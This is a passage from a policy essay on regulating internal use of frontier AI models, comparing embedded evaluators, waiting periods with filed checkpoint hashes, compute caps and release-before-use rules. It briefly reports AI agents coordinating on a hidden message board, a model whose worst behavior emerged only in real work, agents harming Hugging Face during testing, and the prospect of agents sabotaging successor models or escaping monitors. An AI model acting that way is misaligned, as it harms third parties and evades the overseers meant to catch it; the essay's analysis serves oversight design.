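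Evaluators with good access can still miss a problem. OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' message board in May but did not grasp its importance for weeks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A notice requirement can achieve little by itself, as the removals of inspectors general in January 2025 showed. A judge found that the president had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A rule for AI evaluators would work better if removing one carried an automatic penalty. For example, a company that expelled its evaluator could be barred from putting new models into internal use until a replacement started. The regulator should appoint the replacement, and could pay evaluators from fees like those New York charges large developers. A company would still need a way to remove an evaluator who leaked its secrets, but it should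 have to give the regulator its reasons in writing.

Evaluators also need to report to someone other than the company. Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency, but under the accord, auditors report only to the company's board. A law could let companies redact the public version of a report, as Anthropic did with METR's, but require them to give the regulator the full text.

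### The power to block internal use

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk. Officials would have to follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects disputes about individual models because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

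The government has already delayed some public releases. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 post on an AI Futures Project blog, cites export controls on Claude Fable and restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The export controls may have delayed Fable's internal use too, but not its development. If officials can block only releases, a company can keep using a model it cannot release for research.

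A law also has to specify what happens while officials are deciding. A company that can keep using the model in the meantime benefits from delay, as the Transportation Security Administration did with its scanners. But if the company has to wait for approval, an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model indefinitely. Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A similar rule for internal use would be a compromise, giving officials a fixed time to object. Courts could also enforce that deadline more easily than a general duty to monitor, as the Utah off-road vehicle case suggests.

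If Congress wrote these powers into law, a company could not end them, but an administration could still weaken them by leaving posts empty or cutting staff. State laws and private lawsuits would then matter more. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees but adds that liability alone is not enough, because companies' incentives do not match the public's.

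### How a waiting period works

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Amodei wants to allow routine uses, such as writing code to filter data, but prevent models from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

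Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment for each new model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company may lengthen the wait later, and has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The newspaper attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommended 60 to 90 partly to pressure from investors and competitors. That is plausible, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

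Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 60 days. Without a waiting period, the newest model its researchers can use is between 0 and 60 days old, or 30 days on average. A waiting period adds its full length to that average:

| Waiting period | Age of the newest usable model | Average age | How far behind the newest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 to 60 days | 30 days | Never behind |
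| 14 days | 14 to 74 days | 44 days | One model behind for 14 days out of every 60 |
| 60 days | 60 to 120 days | 90 days | Always one model behind |
| 90 days | 90 to 150 days | 120 days | One behind half the time, two behind the other half |

Researchers would have the newest model more than three-quarters of the time with Anthropic's 14-day wait, but never with a 90-day wait. A fixed wait also has more effect as progress speeds up. If the lab finished a model every 20 days, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers four or five models behind.

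The wait also gives testers time to work. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten business days, but they are still a big improvement on the 24 hours it allowed for Mythos Preview.

But more time might not have revealed Mythos Preview's worst behavior, which appeared only when engineers gave it real work. A waiting period that allows only safety tests would delay the discovery of such behavior. Companies should therefore introduce a model gradually after the wait, starting with a few closely monitored users.

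Another weakness of voluntary waits is that the company decides which models count as advancing the frontier and when the wait ends. If it doesn't publish its standard for ending the wait, outsiders cannot tell whether it has met that standard. *openai has already ended an internal pause* criticizes OpenAI for promising to pause until its safeguards met a "Critical" standard that it had never published.

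### Filing a model's fingerprint

A waiting period needs a starting date that the company cannot change later. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the period when the company gives an auditor a checkpoint's hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. An auditor could therefore keep a record of every filed checkpoint without storing weights that someone might steal, whereas Senator Warner's bill would have companies give the weights themselves to the government.

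The company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving groups of agents or long tasks, take longer to find. The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang worries that a ban on further training would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Such a ban could also let improvements in training methods pile up, so that capabilities jumped once training resumed.

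The rule would apply to a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by making many small updates. The company would initially decide whether it had crossed that line, but would face a penalty if it was wrong. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with one incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the permission. US agencies have more freedom under the good-cause exemption, since they decide for themselves when to use it.

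The scheme may have a loophole for a model that retrains itself. annawang does not count continued training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use, so a company could argue that a model is allowed to run its own training during the waiting period. A law should make clear that a model is in internal use if it designs or starts a training run, including its own.

A hash also cannot reveal a model the company never filed or show which model did a particular piece of work. Cryptography may eventually help with the second problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules.

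Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proofs currently have an overhead of 70 to 95 times the normal computation. At that rate, proving one response in every 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 10% to a company's computing costs. Random checks might therefore be practical, but they could not rule out another model running elsewhere, so an inspector would still have to compare the filed hashes with what was on the company's computers.

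### How much time would a wait buy?

The AI Futures Project has modeled how much a waiting period would slow AI progress. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks.

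For the longer wait, the model assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland calls this generous because Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models. The estimates are also medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. They explain that the delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Their results are similar to Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because any mistake in the shared model would affect both.

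Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On these estimates, the proposed wait would add a few months at most. The wait is more useful for giving outsiders time to examine a model before the company relies on it, which would help even if AI progress did not slow.

### Limiting computing power for research

The AI Futures Project is more enthusiastic about capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. Lifland thinks caps are more promising than Amodei's idea of blocking models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security keep up. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as "similarly good or slightly better" than waiting periods, and would ideally use both. A cap would slow research immediately, while restrictions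 on which models researchers can use would have more benefit in the long term.

A company could get around a cap by relabeling some of its research. Suppose the limit is 30% and the company spends 45% of its computing power on improving capabilities. If it relabels a third of that work as safety research, it reports 30%. Much research serves both purposes, so an auditor would find some of these labels hard to dispute.

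Tools for verifying what AI data centers are doing are also not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). David does not claim to be an expert, and is discussing treaties between countries that might cheat. An inspector inside a US company would have an easier job, with access to its records and staff. But a regulator could enforce a cap well and still not know which models a company was using or whether they were safe.

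### Release before use

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but wants the model to be available to the public while the company waits. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. The argument runs as follows:

1. Building a successor is the most dangerous thing a company can do with a model, because an untrustworthy model could corrupt the next one or weaken the barriers meant to contain it.
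2. The problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor.
3. So if a model is too dangerous for the public, it is too dangerous for this research.
4. Public use would help companies find and fix flaws in alignment, alert governments to what AI can do, and make it harder for one company to gain too much power.
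5. Companies will increasingly keep their best models to themselves unless a rule prevents it.

Patel would still let companies take time to add safeguards before release. The public version could even refuse to help with frontier AI research, so competitors could not use it to catch up. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research if Fable had been public for long enough.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that public safety problems are only a subset of research safety problems. A model that strangers can trick into helping with a biological weapon is dangerous to release, but may be safe for 50 vetted engineers with no interest in weapons to use. Patel compares keeping such a model for research to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby, but the comparison may not hold if the model is dangerous only when strangers misuse it.

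Patel's argument about monitoring is stronger. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone build a weapon, they may also miss agents sabotaging the next model. Vetting employees would not prevent that, because the agents would be acting on their own. This supports a narrower conclusion than Patel's, though. A company that holds back a model because it might misbehave on its own should not use it to build a successor, but a company worried only about malicious customers might reasonably do so.

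AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, sums up the proposal as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one. But public release is not always the lower-stakes risk. *Beware delaying public deployment* concludes that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the near term but is likely harmful in the long run. For models that can almost or fully automate AI research, it favors releasing them before using them for research. It also warns that a public model could speed up competitors' research, which Patel's restricted version would only partly prevent. Public use of that version would also reveal little about how the same weights behave with fewer filters and control of a computing cluster.

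Lawmakers could make an exception for models that are too easy to misuse. Instead of releasing the model, the company would give licensed testers full access for the same 90 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that limited access loses most of the benefits of a public release, especially public awareness. But the exception would still be better than forcing a company to choose between releasing a dangerous model and using it without outside scrutiny.

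### Which designs reward keeping a model private?

Any duty that applies only when a model is released gives a company a reason not to release it. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act and liability proposals as measures that could delay releases without delaying internal use.

How much a rule encourages labs to keep models private depends on what it requires. SB 53's transparency report costs little compared with a frontier model's revenue, so it probably keeps few models private. A long test before release, with a real chance that the government would block the release, would have much more effect. Liability is a weaker example. The post assumes that internal use does no direct harm, but OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face during internal testing, and California is suing over it.

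The most promising combination is an inventory of internal models, evaluators who can check it, and a waiting period during which a regulator can object. The inventory depends on the company's honesty unless evaluators check it. Evaluators can only publish what they find, so they need a regulator who can act on it. The table assumes that lawmakers adopt each design by itself unless otherwise noted.

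| Design | Reveals unknown models? | Can outsiders check it? | Can anyone stop the use? | Who can end it? | Effect on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential summaries, as in California | Sometimes | Hardly | No | Lawmakers | Leaves most of it |
| Charnock and colleagues' reports, required by law | Only with an inventory | Not without access | No | Lawmakers | Narrows it |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | If the company gives enough access | Partly | Only the company | The company | Narrows it while the company cooperates |
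| Mandatory inventory, evaluators, waiting period and power to block | Yes | Yes | The regulator | Lawmakers | Closes most of it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | No | Only the company | The company | Leaves it |
| Mandatory 60- to 90-day wait with filed hashes | Only those the company files | Only with inspectors | The rule does, until the wait ends | Lawmakers | Narrows it |
| Cap on research computing | No | Partly | No, it limits only the amount of research | Lawmakers | Leaves it, but slows research |
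| Patel's release before use | Yes, if companies comply | Yes, for the public version | The rule does, until 90 days after release | Lawmakers | Closes much of it, but increases the risk of misuse |
| Tests or approval required only before release | No | Only at release | No | Lawmakers | Widens it by rewarding non-release |
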